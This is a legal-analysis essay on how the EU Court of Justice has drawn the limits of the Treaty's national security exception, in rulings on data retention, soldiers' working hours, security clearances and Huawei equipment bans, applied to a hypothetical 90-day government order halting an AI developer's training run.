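These conditions are more generous to governments than those proposed by the Court's adviser, Campos Sánchez-Bordona. He would have applied Tele2 to terrorism largely unchanged and allowed general storage only in "genuinely exceptional situations", meaning an imminent threat or extraordinary risk grave enough for a state to declare an official state of emergency. The Court required no such declaration. It also relaxed the usual rule that there must be some link between the people whose data a company stores and the danger in question. The existence of a serious enough threat to national security is sufficient to establish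 that link, even for millions of people who are not suspected of anything.

The Conseil d'État had also asked whether the "right to security" in Article 6 of the Charter could justify the storage duty. The Advocate General thought this misread Article 6, which protects people against arbitrary arrest and detention. Public security, which he considered vital to a democracy, is a legitimate aim that a state may weigh against individual rights, but it is not the right in Article 6. The Court also declined to read Article 6 as requiring states to take particular measures against crime.

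Zalnieriute (2020) notes in *The Future of Data Retention Regimes and National Security in the EU* that the Court based both judgments on the e-Privacy Directive and the Charter. The time limits and safeguards therefore address the dangers of mass data collection, above all to privacy. An order halting an AI developer would mainly affect the company's freedom to do business. A court could also require a genuine threat, a time limit and independent review for such an order, but it would be reasoning by analogy.

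### What states may require of providers

According to the Court's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), EU law precludes national legislation that requires "general and indiscriminate transmission or retention" of traffic and location data, whether to fight crime in general or to protect national security. But the judgments contain several exceptions, which depend on what the state demands and why.

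| What the state requires of providers | To protect national security | To fight serious crime |
|---|---|---|
| Pass everyone's traffic and location data to the agencies | No | No |
| Store everyone's traffic and location data as a standing rule | No | No |
| Store everyone's traffic and location data for a limited period | Yes, under a serious threat and with independent review | No |
| Run automated analysis on everyone's traffic and location data | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
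| Store data on particular groups of people or places | Yes, for a limited period | Yes, for a limited period |
| Store the IP addresses from which people connect | Yes, for a limited period | Yes, for a limited period |

Providers may also have to keep records of their customers' civil identity, even for the investigation of minor offences, because a name and address reveal little about how someone communicates. The Court allowed real-time collection of traffic and location data only for people whom the authorities have a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism, and only after a court or independent authority has approved it. In urgent cases the approval may follow shortly afterwards.

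A state facing a serious threat can require companies to store everyone's data, but not to hand it all to its agencies. The difference is that while the companies hold the data, an agency has to meet objective criteria each time it wants to see some of it. Under section 94, the agencies received everything at the outset, including the data of people without even a remote connection to any threat. The Court held in *Privacy International* that such legislation exceeds what is strictly necessary, even for national security.

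The British tribunal had already found that the same practice, once made public, complied with the European Convention. On its findings, Privacy International would have lost this part of the case if EU law had not applied, so the dispute over the scope of EU law decided the outcome.

Commentators disagreed about who had won. Tzanou and Karyda, in *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net*, ask in their subtitle whether the judgments were one step forward and two steps back. The Belgian Constitutional Court had asked whether it could keep the 2016 law in force temporarily to avoid legal uncertainty, and the Court of Justice said no. But the French Conseil d'État interpreted the ruling in a way that left much of the French system in place.

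### Did the Court let a directive define a Treaty clause?

In both judgments, the Court first decided from Articles 1(3), 3 and 15(1) that the e-Privacy Directive covered the measures, and only then held, in a single paragraph, that Article 4(2) TEU did not change this. That order is a problem because treaties rank above directives. The way the Court distinguished the passenger-data case makes the problem worse. If Article 4(2) limits what EU law can govern, that limit cannot depend on whether the EU legislature wrote "processing operations" or "activities". Otherwise the legislature could reduce the member states' reserved powers by drafting its exclusions more narrowly.

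A defender of the judgments can reply that Article 4(2) determines who is responsible for national security and is not that kind of limit. A state must still exercise that responsibility consistently with EU law, as it must with its power over direct taxation. The EU has the power to harmonise privacy rules for phone companies, and nobody in these cases asked the Court to annul the directive for exceeding that power. On this view, the directive defines only its own scope, and Article 4(2) never removed phone companies from that scope.

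This is probably the more natural reading of the treaties, but it is the point the nine governments disputed, and the Court offered little argument in response. The three precedents it cited all concerned EU rules that plainly applied to the state in question, and none of them explains the sentence added in 2007.

The Advocate General's practical argument is stronger. If a government could avoid EU law just by invoking national security, no judge applying EU law could check whether the measure really concerned national security. That is a good reason to reject a purpose test that governments apply to themselves, but a weaker reason to reject one that a court supervises. The Court could have first asked whether a measure really concerned national security, using the definition it gave later in *La Quadrature du Net*, and gone no further if it did. Neither the judgments nor the Opinion properly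 considers this option.

The Court read the national security exception in the light of Article 4(2) when it ranked national security above the fight against crime. Because of that ranking, a state may sometimes order the storage of everyone's data. This partly answers the complaint that the Court left the clause without effect. Governments gained more room to act, but not the freedom from review they had asked for.

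The objection would differ in a dispute over an AI stop order if the company relied on the Treaty freedom to provide services. Both sides would then be invoking provisions of equal rank, and the Court would have to reconcile them without a directive to settle the matter. The 2020 formula would help the company, but it establishes only that the "mere fact" of a security purpose does not take a measure outside EU law. A government could still argue that something else about its measure does, as the Court held of German conscription in 2003.

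## What have later rulings left to the member states alone?

Since October 2020 the Court of Justice has ruled on the limits of EU law in disputes about soldiers' working hours, drivers' penalty points, a parliamentary inquiry and a Slovak company's security clearance. It has usually found that EU law covers part of a field, and rarely that it covers all or none of it.

| Field | Outside EU law | Within EU law |
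|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Conscription, the choice of military operations and the intensity of training | Working hours in routine jobs such as repairs and administration |
| Classified information | Access to the state's own secrets | Access to the EU's secrets |
| Surveillance | What intelligence services do with their own equipment | What phone and internet companies must do for them |
| Personal data held by public bodies | Processing by state authorities to safeguard national security | Road-safety registers and, in principle, parliamentary inquiries |

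The actor test distinguishes measures that regulate private parties from actions the state takes by itself. It explains the line on surveillance but not the other three, because armies, road-safety authorities and parliaments are all organs of the state.

### When the state acts by itself

Latvia's road safety authority enters drivers' penalty points in a national register. Under Latvian law, anyone who had a driver's national identification number could find out that driver's points, and businesses could obtain the data and pass it on. A driver complained to Latvia's Constitutional Court, which asked the EU Court of Justice how the GDPR applied. The regulation does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example of such activities.

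A public body kept this register and disclosed it under a statute, without ordering any company to do anything. In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), the Court held that this was not enough to exclude the GDPR. The exclusion covers only processing by state authorities for an activity "intended to safeguard national security" or one in the same category. The Court described such activities in much the same words it had used to define national security in 2020. Road safety does not fit that description, so the GDPR applied, and the Court ruled against the Latvian law.

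The exclusion therefore applies only when a state authority does the processing and does it for national security. The 2020 definition had governed only what a state could justify, but now it also helped to decide whether the regulation applied. This is a kind of purpose test, though not the one the governments had wanted. Judges apply it, and it only narrows the exemption for the state's own bodies.

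An Austrian case tested how closely an activity must relate to national security to fall outside EU law. Parliament had set up a committee of inquiry into possible political influence on the domestic security agency. A witness asked for anonymity, but parliament published the minutes online with the witness's full name, as Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 106* reports. The witness complained to the data protection authority, and the dispute reached Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, which asked whether the GDPR covers such inquiries.

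The GDPR applies in principle to a parliamentary committee of inquiry, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-33/22* (2024), unless the committee "in fact carries out an activity intended to safeguard national security". Investigating a security agency is not in itself such an activity. The committee's task is to hold the executive to account, and the Court saw no sign that this inquiry had any other purpose, but it left Austrian judges to verify that.

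### Soldiers' hours and soldiers' vaccinations

B. K., a non-commissioned officer in the Slovenian army, spent seven days a month on uninterrupted guard duty at his barracks between February 2014 and July 2015. The defence ministry counted eight hours of each day as work and paid a stand-by allowance of 20% of basic salary for the other hours. B. K. sued for overtime. France and Spain argued that Article 4(2) TEU excludes the organisation of a state's armed forces, including soldiers' hours, from EU law.

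The Grand Chamber disagreed in *B. K. v Republika Slovenija* (2021). It explained that the Dory ruling, which had left conscription to Germany, did not help the two governments because EU law does not deal with compulsory military service, whereas a directive harmonises working time. This is consistent, but, as in 2020, it lets EU legislation set the limit of a Treaty clause.

The Court then gave Article 4(2) more influence over the result than it had in 2020. The working-time rules, in the words of the press release *Judgment in Case C-742/19* (2021), "must not hinder the proper performance of those essential functions", meaning the defence of territory and national security. The directive already had an exception for public service activities whose special features inevitably conflict with it. The Court read that exception in the light of the Treaty and held that the directive does not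 apply to guard duty in four situations:

- during initial training, operational training or an actual military operation;
- when the work is so particular that the army cannot rotate staff, for instance because it is extremely sensitive;
- during exceptional events, when full compliance would endanger measures essential to protect the public;
- when a rota would inevitably damage a military operation.

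The first of these also applies in peacetime. The directive still covers administration, maintenance, repairs and medical work unless they are part of an operation or its immediate preparation.

France lost its argument about the directive's scope but got much of what it wanted in practice. The Court accepted France's argument that training must reproduce the conditions of real operations, including the most extreme ones. It rejected France's claim that the directive leaves no flexibility for the soldiers it does cover, citing the directive's special rules for guarding and for services that must run without interruption.

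Even where the exception applies, the state must protect soldiers' health and safety as far as possible. The Court left open whether it applied to B. K. The Slovenian Supreme Court had described his duty as regular peacetime work in which nothing unforeseen had happened. But under the army's rules, guard duty is a combat task in peacetime and guards may use lethal force, and the Court accepted that the national judges might classify it as a military operation. B. K. had little to gain from EU law in any case, because the directive regulates hours and leaves the rate of pay for stand-by time to national law.

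Each member state alone decides which military operations are appropriate and how intense the training for them must be. The Court said it could not review those decisions because they fall outside the scope of EU law. This is probably the clearest example since 2020 of a power that Article 4(2) leaves entirely to the member states.

An Italian case had a similar outcome for a different reason. Italy suspended a senior army engineer in January 2022 for refusing the Covid-19 vaccination required of military personnel. The officer claimed discrimination on grounds of belief and in comparison with civilian staff. The Court ruled in June 2026 that the EU's equal treatment directive covers neither claim. The Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) explains that the directive does not concern differences between professional categories, and that scientific objections to a health policy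 are opinions, not a "belief".

The Charter did not apply because no EU rule covered the vaccination duty. The Court's summary does not mention Article 4(2), and the same reasoning would presumably have applied to a vaccination duty for teachers, so the officer's military status was not the reason the case fell outside EU law.

### Serious crime is not national security

The Court has kept its 2020 position on phone and internet companies. A threat to national security is still the only ground for storing everybody's traffic and location data, and the dispute is now about what counts as such a threat.

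*Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, decided in April 2022, concerned a man convicted of murder by an Irish court. The prosecution had used phone data that a 2011 law required operators to keep. At the hearing, the European Commission, which usually argues for a wide application of EU law, suggested that particularly serious crime could be treated like a threat to national security. The Court rejected this. In reasoning quoted in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* (Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, 2025), it distinguished a national security threat from the "general and permanent risk" of disturbances, much as it had in 2020, and also from that of serious offences. A state therefore can't treat murder, which happens every year in every member state, as a permanent emergency.

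Denmark argued more narrowly that if companies are already storing everyone's data because of a real security threat, the police should be able to use it to solve serious crimes. The Court rejected this too, because the ban on storing everyone's data to fight crime would then have little effect.

In *SpaceNet*, decided in September 2022, two German providers challenged a law that set storage periods of four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other data, much shorter than those in the Irish law. The Court still found it incompatible with EU law, because it covered practically the whole population and even a few weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about a person's private life.

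Both rulings concern what a state can justify, since EU law plainly applied to the companies. But the Court now uses much the same definition of national security when deciding whether the GDPR applies. A government that cannot justify a measure by presenting serious crime as a national security threat would therefore be very unlikely to escape the GDPR with that argument. A government that wanted to stop an AI developer because criminals might misuse its model would face the same problem. It would have to show a danger to the state or to society as a whole.

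### Companies that handle the state's secrets

Some measures affect a private company but concern something that belongs to the state. In September 2018, Protectus, a Slovak company, received a national clearance to see Slovak information classified up to "Top Secret". Two months later, it received a certificate giving it access to EU information classified as secret.

The Slovak security authority then learned that the company or its board members were under criminal investigation. It also learned that the company had paid "unusual sums" to other firms under investigation and was suspected of bidding for the same contracts as a company under common control. The authority also had classified evidence. In August 2020 it revoked the national clearance and, solely because of that revocation, the EU certificate. When the company went to court, its lawyer asked to see the classified evidence.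 The authority released two documents and withheld the rest to protect its sources.

In *Protectus* (2024), the company could invoke the Charter right to an effective remedy only if Slovakia was implementing EU law, and the Grand Chamber decided that question separately for each authorisation.

The Court concluded that revoking the national clearance did not implement EU law. EU law has no general rules on access to information that a member state has classified, and the Slovak law neither gave effect to an EU rule nor affected how one applied. The Court did not need Article 4(2) to reach this conclusion.

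Revoking the EU certificate did implement EU law. A 2013 Council decision requires contractors to hold this certificate before they can work with the Council's secrets, and it sets minimum checks for issuing one. Slovakia, Estonia and France argued that the power to withdraw it remained with the member states. The Court replied that this discretion was part of the EU scheme, even though Slovak law set the conditions for withdrawal and Protectus had no contract with the Council. In one paragraph, the Court rejected Slovakia's argument from Article 4(2), repeating its 2020 position that a security purpose cannot by itself make EU law inapplicable.

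Both parts of the decision were directed at the same private company, but only one came within EU law. A measure that affects a private party therefore falls under EU law only if an EU rule covers it. But the Slovak court had asked only about the Charter, so the ruling does not settle whether a company in another position could have relied on the internal-market rules.

In practice the two halves were hard to keep apart. Slovakia had withdrawn the EU certificate only because it had withdrawn the national clearance, so the company could not challenge the one without knowing the reasons for the other. The Court held that effective review required access to those reasons, subject to limits that protect state security. Protectus thus gained some protection under EU law against the consequences of a decision to which EU law did not apply. (Slovakia had created the link between the two authorisations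 itself and could presumably remove it.)

A government can still revoke a company's security clearance largely on its own terms. Doing so would not stop an AI developer that does only civilian work, because it doesn't need state secrets to train a model.

In the reverse situation, a state's intelligence services want to use data collected under an EU scheme. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou note that in a 2022 case on airline passenger records, the Court was much less willing to accept that the aim of fighting terrorism also covered monitoring by those services. The EU directive on those records limits their use to fighting terrorism and serious crime. A state that uses an EU instrument has to accept its limits, even for its own agencies.

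### Is the exclusion too narrow or too wide?

The later rulings give some support to the complaint that the Court has emptied the national security clause of content. France argued for a broader exclusion in the 2020 cases, the Slovenian case and *Protectus*, and lost on the main point each time. The national clearance and the Italian vaccination duty fell outside EU law because no EU rule covered them, not because they concerned security. In *Protectus* the Court wrote that EU law had no such rules "at the present stage of its development", which suggests that new EU legislation could reduce what is left to the member states.

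But the complaint goes too far, because no EU court will tell a government which military operations to conduct, how hard to train its soldiers or whether to have conscription. Even where EU law applies to the armed forces, Article 4(2) can change what that law requires, as it did for soldiers' working hours.

Poland's written defence in the refugee relocation case also gives good reason not to let governments define the clause themselves. As Boková (2022) recounts in *Exploring the Concept of Essential State Functions*, Poland argued that national security included "cultural security", and that people with beliefs incompatible with its constitutional values might be among those relocated. On that reading, a government could call almost any objection to immigration a matter of national security. The Court answered the argument from Article 4(2) in a single sentence, which Boková criticises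 as "rather mysterious". Neither the Court nor scholars have made clear what the duty to respect essential state functions adds.

Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou make the opposite complaint, that too much surveillance still escapes EU law. Their main example is Pegasus, spyware that gives its user complete access to a target's phone. An agency that runs such software itself does not need to order a phone company to do anything, so it can stay outside EU law while learning far more than call records would show. They also discuss Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments. When public agencies and private suppliers work this closely, it is hard to tell which of them is acting. The Latvian ruling may help a little, since it limits the GDPR's exclusion to processing by state authorities. The GDPR would therefore probably apply to a supplier that processes the data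 itself, but not to an agency that only buys the software.

Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou also doubt that judges can reliably separate national security from public security. The Court has defined public security to include the functioning of institutions, the survival of the population and even military interests, all of which sound like national security. The remaining difference may be one of time, between a threat that is present or foreseeable and a risk that is general and permanent. Their criticism is fair because a risk can be both foreseeable and permanent.

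One proposal is to look at the person whose data is at stake instead of the body that handles it, so that EU fundamental rights would apply to spyware as they do to data retention. But nearly all intelligence work involves data about someone, so the Treaty clause would leave very little under governments' sole responsibility. The proposal would also do little for an AI developer ordered to stop training a model, because the company's complaint would be about its business, not its personal data.

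## What do the Huawei and procurement cases say about security orders against companies?

The closest parallels to an order against a private AI developer are two cases in which companies complain that a government's security decision has damaged their business. Estonia limited how long a mobile operator could use Huawei equipment, and Lithuania kept two suppliers out of public contracts. The Court of Justice had not given judgment in either case as of early December 2026, so the best guidance comes from the Opinions of two Advocates General.

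Both Advocates General think EU law applies and the government may still win. In a third dispute, a Danish court found in June 2026 that an order to remove Huawei equipment was lawful, but it made the state pay the company about 12 million dollars.

### Estonia's permits for Huawei equipment

Elisa Eesti is one of three nationwide mobile operators in Estonia. Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court* explains that Elisa's core network, which controls all the traffic, uses equipment from the European companies Ericsson and Nokia. Huawei made Elisa's radio network, the base stations that phones connect to, and the dispute is only about that part.

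Estonian network operators need official approval for their hardware and software. After Elisa applied in 2022, the consumer protection and technical supervision office consulted the government's cybersecurity council and granted only temporary permits. These ran until 31 December 2025 for 5G equipment and 31 December 2029 for older networks, according to the law firm Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026). In effect, Elisa had to remove the equipment by those dates.

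Estonian law sets twelve criteria for deciding whether a manufacturer is high-risk. Just Security lists four, all about the manufacturer's home country: whether it disregards democracy and human rights, behaves aggressively in cyberspace, has carried out cyberattacks on EU member states, and can give the manufacturer orders without independent judicial control. The authorities relied mainly on Huawei having made the equipment, and much less on the technical features of each component. Elisa objected that the authorities had not shown that a risk existed, how likely it was, or what damage it could cause.

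The administrative court in Tallinn sent the Court of Justice six questions. Seven other governments submitted observations, including those of Denmark, France and Sweden.

### Does EU telecommunications law apply?

The first two questions were whether the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive on phone and internet networks, covers rules like Estonia's, and whether Article 4(2) TEU places such rules outside its scope. Advocate General Ćapeta concluded that the Code applies. Its Article 40(1) requires member states to make operators manage security risks through appropriate and proportionate measures. According to MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism*, she reads network security as covering hardware and software. A national rule about which equipment operators may use is therefore one way to carry out the Article 40(1) duty.

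The Tallinn court also cited Article 1(3)(c), under which the Code is "without prejudice to" what member states do for public order, public security and defence. Ćapeta replied by repeating the Court's 2020 statement that a security purpose alone does not make EU law inapplicable.

The Estonian case is easier for EU law than the 90-day stop order, because the Code requires member states to protect network security. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026) states that EU and national security interests "converge" here. If the judges adopt this view, they will leave open what happens when no EU legislation covers the danger.

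The third question was whether the approval requirement is a "condition" or a "restriction". Article 12(1) of the Code gives companies the freedom to provide networks, subject to the conditions in the Code. A state may stop them only where necessary on grounds such as public security. Courts review restrictions more strictly than conditions, so a government would prefer its rule to count as a condition.

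Ćapeta accepts that security is a condition under the Code, but she treats the particular measure a state chooses for that purpose as a restriction. Otherwise, as Covington explains, states could easily limit the freedom and undermine the single market in networks that the Code is meant to create. Ćapeta also notes that EU law generally treats a duty to get permission before trading, providing services or moving capital as a restriction. That reasoning is not specific to telecommunications, so a government that required AI companies to get permission to train a model could not easily avoid review by calling the requirement a condition.

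The fourth question concerned Elisa's procedural argument that Estonia could not apply its approval rules because it had not notified the European Commission of them, as Elisa said it was required to. It is unclear whether Estonia did notify the Commission. Ćapeta thinks a failure to notify would not help Elisa, because the Code does not make national rules wait for the Commission's approval or for a fixed period. MediaLaws contrasts this with the EU's separate notification procedure for technical regulations, where failure to notify does make a national rule inapplicable.

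### How specific must the risk assessment be?

The fifth question was about proportionality, and a government could lose on this point. Ćapeta accepted the aim, since disrupting a telecommunications network can harm the rest of the economy and everyday life. But a general suspicion of the manufacturer is not enough. According to Covington, the authorities should consider the equipment's intended use, whether the risks from a foreign state extend to the manufacturer, and whether the risks from the manufacturer extend to the particular hardware and software. In Elisa's case, the authorities may start from China's conduct, but they must then explain why it makes Huawei a risk and why Huawei's involvement makes these base stations dangerous.

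The test is probably less demanding than it sounds. Ćapeta left the result to the Tallinn court but, as Covington reports, broadly approved of the level of detail that the Estonian system requires. Yet the authorities had relied mainly on the manufacturer's identity, and several of their criteria concern only its home country. She says, in a passage quoted by MediaLaws, that the analysis "may involve, for example," risks related to the type of equipment, the manufacturer "or" its home state. A government could read this as requiring only one of the three, which would leave little of the requirement to look at the actual equipment, so the judges will need to settle whether one is enough.

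Ćapeta also thinks the EU courts cannot assess the risk from a manufacturer, because that requires "deep knowledge of the technical, political and security aspects". A national court should check that the authorities have given reasonable explanations for finding a genuine risk, and it may use special techniques to examine secret information. This review of whether a risk exists is close to the lighter review that the United Kingdom asked for in *Sirdar*, the 1999 case about the Royal Marines' chef. If the national court accepts that there is a risk, it must still decide whether the measure is proportionate.

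The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that Estonia relied on joint risk assessments at EU level and by the member states. These included work on the "5G toolbox", a set of agreed measures for securing 5G networks that recommends restricting high-risk suppliers. These documents are not binding, but Ćapeta lets national authorities draw on them. The assessments make it harder to argue that Estonia invented the danger or used it as a pretext for protecting European manufacturers.

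Member states agree about the risk but not about the remedy. According to Just Security, reviews by the Commission and others found that only ten or eleven member states had adopted concrete legal measures against high-risk suppliers. Elisa could cite the remaining states as evidence that a ban is unnecessary, but that would probably not be enough, because the Court does not normally find a measure disproportionate just because other states have chosen a more lenient one.

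### Lithuania's excluded bidders

Lithuania passed its law on excluding bidders for national security reasons in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Biondi* (2026) describes the two companies affected. Autovici was bidding to sell and hire out passenger cars when the competent authority told the buyer that Autovici had connections with foreign actors regarded as a threat. Skinest Baltija lost a tender for railway equipment because of similar information and two 2018 government decrees that had prohibited the railway company from signing contracts with it in earlier tenders. Both companies sued, and the Lithuanian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the Lithuanian law was compatible with EU law.

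The EU's procurement directives list the grounds on which a public buyer may exclude a bidder, such as corruption, but Lithuania's security ground is not on the list. The companies could argue that a state may not add to the list, and the government could argue that EU law does not deal with the matter at all. Advocate General Biondi considers that Lithuania was free to create the ground because the directives do not govern it, but that the general principles of EU law still apply.

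Biondi bases the first half of this on a clause in each directive that disapplies it where a state cannot protect its essential security interests by less intrusive means. The second half is harder to explain, because in *Protectus* a company could invoke a Charter right only if an EU rule covered the decision, and Biondi has just set the directives aside. The best explanation is probably that the Treaty freedoms still cover the contract. Since 2000 the Court has held that public contracts outside the procurement directives must still respect those freedoms if companies from other member states might be interested.

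If the judges accept this, it will matter more to an AI developer than the Estonian case, because general rules of EU law could then control a kind of security decision that no EU legislation deals with.

Besides an individual and proportionate assessment, reasons and access to a court, Biondi proposes these safeguards for a company that a state excludes:

- The security authority's evidence must be recent enough to show the current threat, and the threat must be relevant to the contract in question.
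- The authority must decide case by case how long the exclusion lasts.
- The company must have a chance to give its views and see the file, as far as national security allows.
- The authority must tell the company at least the substance of the decision, but it need not disclose classified information.
- The court that reviews the decision must be able to see all the evidence, including the confidential part.

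Lithuania could struggle to meet the requirement for recent and relevant evidence. The decrees against Skinest Baltija were already about four years old when the new law was passed, so the authority would need newer information to support them. In Autovici's case, the authority would have to explain how the company's foreign connections matter to supplying cars. It might be able to do so if, for instance, the cars were for officials whose movements a foreign service would like to follow.

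Biondi allows the security authority's opinion to bind the public buyer. Hungary has a similar arrangement in immigration cases, and Matevžič objects that it prevents the immigration authority from judging for itself whether a measure is necessary and proportionate. Biondi would require the security authority to make that assessment instead. The weakness is that the body responsible for detecting threats would also decide how much weight the company's interests deserve, and only a court could correct it. But unlike the foreigners in Hungary, the company would at least know the substance of the decision it is challenging.

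He does not require the buyer to mention the security ground in the tender documents, because that ground comes from a law that applies to everyone, and a reasonably careful bidder should know about it.

### Who pays for a security order?

Under Article 17(1) of the Charter, a state must pay fair compensation if it deprives someone of their possessions, but normally owes nothing if it only regulates how the owner uses them. Elisa's permits were shorter than the useful life of its equipment, so the Tallinn court's sixth question was whether Estonia had in effect deprived the company of the equipment for the rest of its useful life.

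Ćapeta thinks Estonia had only limited the use of the equipment. Covington says this is because Elisa could keep using it until the end dates. Ćapeta also thinks a company may be entitled to compensation if the burden on it is disproportionately heavy, even where the restriction itself is necessary, so the firm's headline that compensation "is not required" is too simple.

According to MediaLaws, the Tallinn court would have to examine whether Elisa had enough time to adapt, counting from the day Estonia first proposed the new rules and not from the day it refused a longer permit. The court would also have to ask which market risks a prudent operator could have anticipated. A company that kept buying Huawei equipment after governments had begun to discuss a ban would therefore have a weaker claim.

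A Danish court has already awarded compensation on similar facts. TDC NET, the country's largest operator of digital infrastructure, had used Huawei equipment since 2011 in a system that increases the capacity of its fibre network. In 2023 the Centre for Cybersecurity, a government agency, ordered TDC NET to remove it. On 24 June 2026 the Eastern High Court in Copenhagen ruled that the order amounted to expropriation, which entitled the company to full compensation under the Danish Constitution. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m* (Xu, 2026) reports the court's three main reasons. The company had built the network in good faith, it had to replace practically all of it, and the order was aimed specifically at TDC NET and went beyond ordinary regulation.

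The company had also argued that the order was illegal, but lost on that point. The court awarded the company only 80 million of the 195 million kroner it had claimed, because the company's calculation of its loss was too uncertain, according to a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., *Staten skal betale 80 millioner til TDC for at fjerne Huawei-udstyr* (2026).

The agency had used powers in a 2021 act on suppliers to critical telecommunications networks. The government's bill, *Forslag til Lov om leverandørsikkerhed i den kritiske teleinfrastruktur* (Folketinget, 2021), let the agency ban an existing contract only in special cases, where the contract posed a substantial threat to the security of the state and no milder measure could be effective. The bill also promised full compensation whenever a ban amounted to expropriation, so the main dispute in court was whether this ban did.

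The bill also had an unusual procedure for secret evidence. A security-cleared lawyer would see the evidence on the company's behalf but could not discuss the case with the company afterwards. The judges could order the disclosure of evidence they thought need not be secret. The minister could then withdraw that evidence from the case instead, and the judges who had seen it would have to step down. The company would be protected from a judgment based on that evidence but might never learn what it was. This is hard to reconcile with Biondi's view that the court must see everything on which the decision is based.

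The Danish state argued that TDC had brought the loss on itself by extending its Huawei contract when it was already clear that Huawei had spied on TDC. (Huawei has denied American accusations that it spies for China.) This argument is much the same as Ćapeta's point about the prudent operator, but the High Court still found that TDC had acted in good faith. The ruling is not final, because the state has appealed to the Supreme Court on whether the order was expropriation (B.T., *Staten fortsætter opgør mod TDC i Højesteret*, 2026). TDC was considering an appeal over the amount (Jacobsen, *Huawei-sag fortsætter*, 2026).

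The Danish judgment rests on the national constitution and does not interpret Article 4(2) TEU. But it is compatible with Ćapeta's Opinion, because the Charter sets a minimum level of protection and a national constitution may give property owners more. MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute* reports that the Danish ministry responsible for public safety warned that the Estonian case could affect Denmark's telecommunications security law.

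The amounts at stake could become far larger under the Commission's proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which would let it order operators throughout the EU to remove equipment from high-risk countries. Operators warn that replacing Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE could cost €40 billion, about four times what the Commission has acknowledged (Udinmwen, 2026, *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more*).

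A 90-day stop order would probably count as a limit on the use of property, since the AI company would keep its chips, its data and the partly trained model. It would not have to replace anything, which makes its claim weaker than TDC NET's. But the order would single out one company and give it no time to adapt, so a court applying the Danish reasoning or Ćapeta's could still award some compensation. The company could easily calculate the cost of its idle chips, but it would struggle to prove the value of three months lost in a race with competitors.

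### How far the parallel with AI goes

Estonia, Lithuania and Denmark were worried about what a supplier might do for a foreign power. A government that stops a domestic AI developer may be worried about the model itself, for instance that it could help people attack power grids. Ćapeta's test, which moves from a foreign state to a manufacturer to its equipment, does not fit that worry. The government would have to explain how the particular training run could produce something dangerous. Ćapeta also accepts that authorities may assess manufacturers from outside the EU differently from European ones, but a government acting against a European AI company could not rely on that distinction.

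The Huawei orders also left the operators in business. Elisa and TDC NET had to buy from another supplier, which was expensive, but they could still sell phone and data services. The stop order would halt the developer's main activity, although only for 90 days. A court would probably expect a stronger reason for that than for a change of supplier with several years' notice.

In the Lithuanian case, the state was choosing whom to buy from. Customers normally have wide freedom to refuse a supplier, and Autovici could still sell cars to everyone else. An AI company under a stop order could not train its model for any customer, public or private. If a company that loses one tender is entitled to reasons, a hearing and a judge who sees the whole file, it would be odd to give less to a company that has to stop work altogether. But Autovici can claim those safeguards because EU law governs public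 contracts, and the AI company would first have to show that EU law governs the order against it.

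## Would an order stopping a private AI developer fall outside EU law?

No court has ruled on a government order to stop an AI training run, so any answer has to be inferred from earlier rulings. Those rulings suggest that EU law would govern such an order against an ordinary private developer. The government would then have to justify the order in court, though it might well succeed.

Suppose a privately owned company in one member state sells access to its AI models to customers in several others and has no defence contract. A minister, acting under a national security statute, orders it to stop a training run for 90 days.

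### Purpose and actor

The order fits the Court's 2020 definition of national security if the minister has grounds to think the finished model could help people shut down the power grid or make a dangerous pathogen. It does not fit if the aim is to protect jobs, to give a competitor time to catch up or to prevent ordinary crime such as fraud.

AI complicates this because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until the company has trained it. But the Court accepts foreseeable threats as well as present ones, so uncertainty does not rule out a national security purpose. At this stage a court would probably ask only whether the minister's reason concerns national security, and assess the strength of the evidence later.

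A genuine security purpose cannot by itself take the order outside EU law. The actor test also suggests that EU law applies, because the company does the training. A ban on doing business is the most obvious kind of restriction that the internal-market rules cover, so a government is unlikely to avoid EU law by arguing that the AI company only has to stop, whereas the phone companies in the 2020 cases had to do something for the state.

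But after *Protectus*, the Slovak security-clearance case, the company has to show that the order regulates a private party and also name an EU rule that covers the order.

### The freedom to provide services

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models such as large language models, but it has its own national security exclusion, so a developer would want a second argument. The best one relies on Article 56 TFEU, which protects the freedom to provide services to customers in other member states.

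Article 56 cases typically involve a state keeping foreign firms out. Here the state restricts its own company, but the Court has long applied the freedom to provide services to that situation too. In *Alpine Investments* (1995), the Dutch finance ministry had banned a Dutch firm from cold-calling people, in the Netherlands or abroad, to sell them commodity futures. The Court held that the ban restricted the freedom to provide services because it deprived the firm of a quick way to reach customers in other member states. It still upheld the ban as a way to protect investors' confidence in the Dutch financial markets.

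EU law can apply even if only part of a business's trade is with other member states. *Carpenter* (2002) concerned a British man who sold advertising space, partly to clients in other member states. The United Kingdom wanted to deport his wife. The Court reasoned that separating the couple would damage their family life and therefore the conditions in which he provided his services. Many lawyers regard this as an extreme case. An order halting a business's own work has a much closer connection with the services it sells than the deportation in *Carpenter* did.

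The government's better objection is that the order does not stop the company from selling anything. Customers abroad can keep using its existing models and lose only three months' access to the next one. In *Groenveld* (1979), the Court let the Netherlands ban makers of meat products from processing horsemeat, even for export, because the rule applied to production in general and did not single out exports. A government could likewise describe the stop order as a limit on domestic production.

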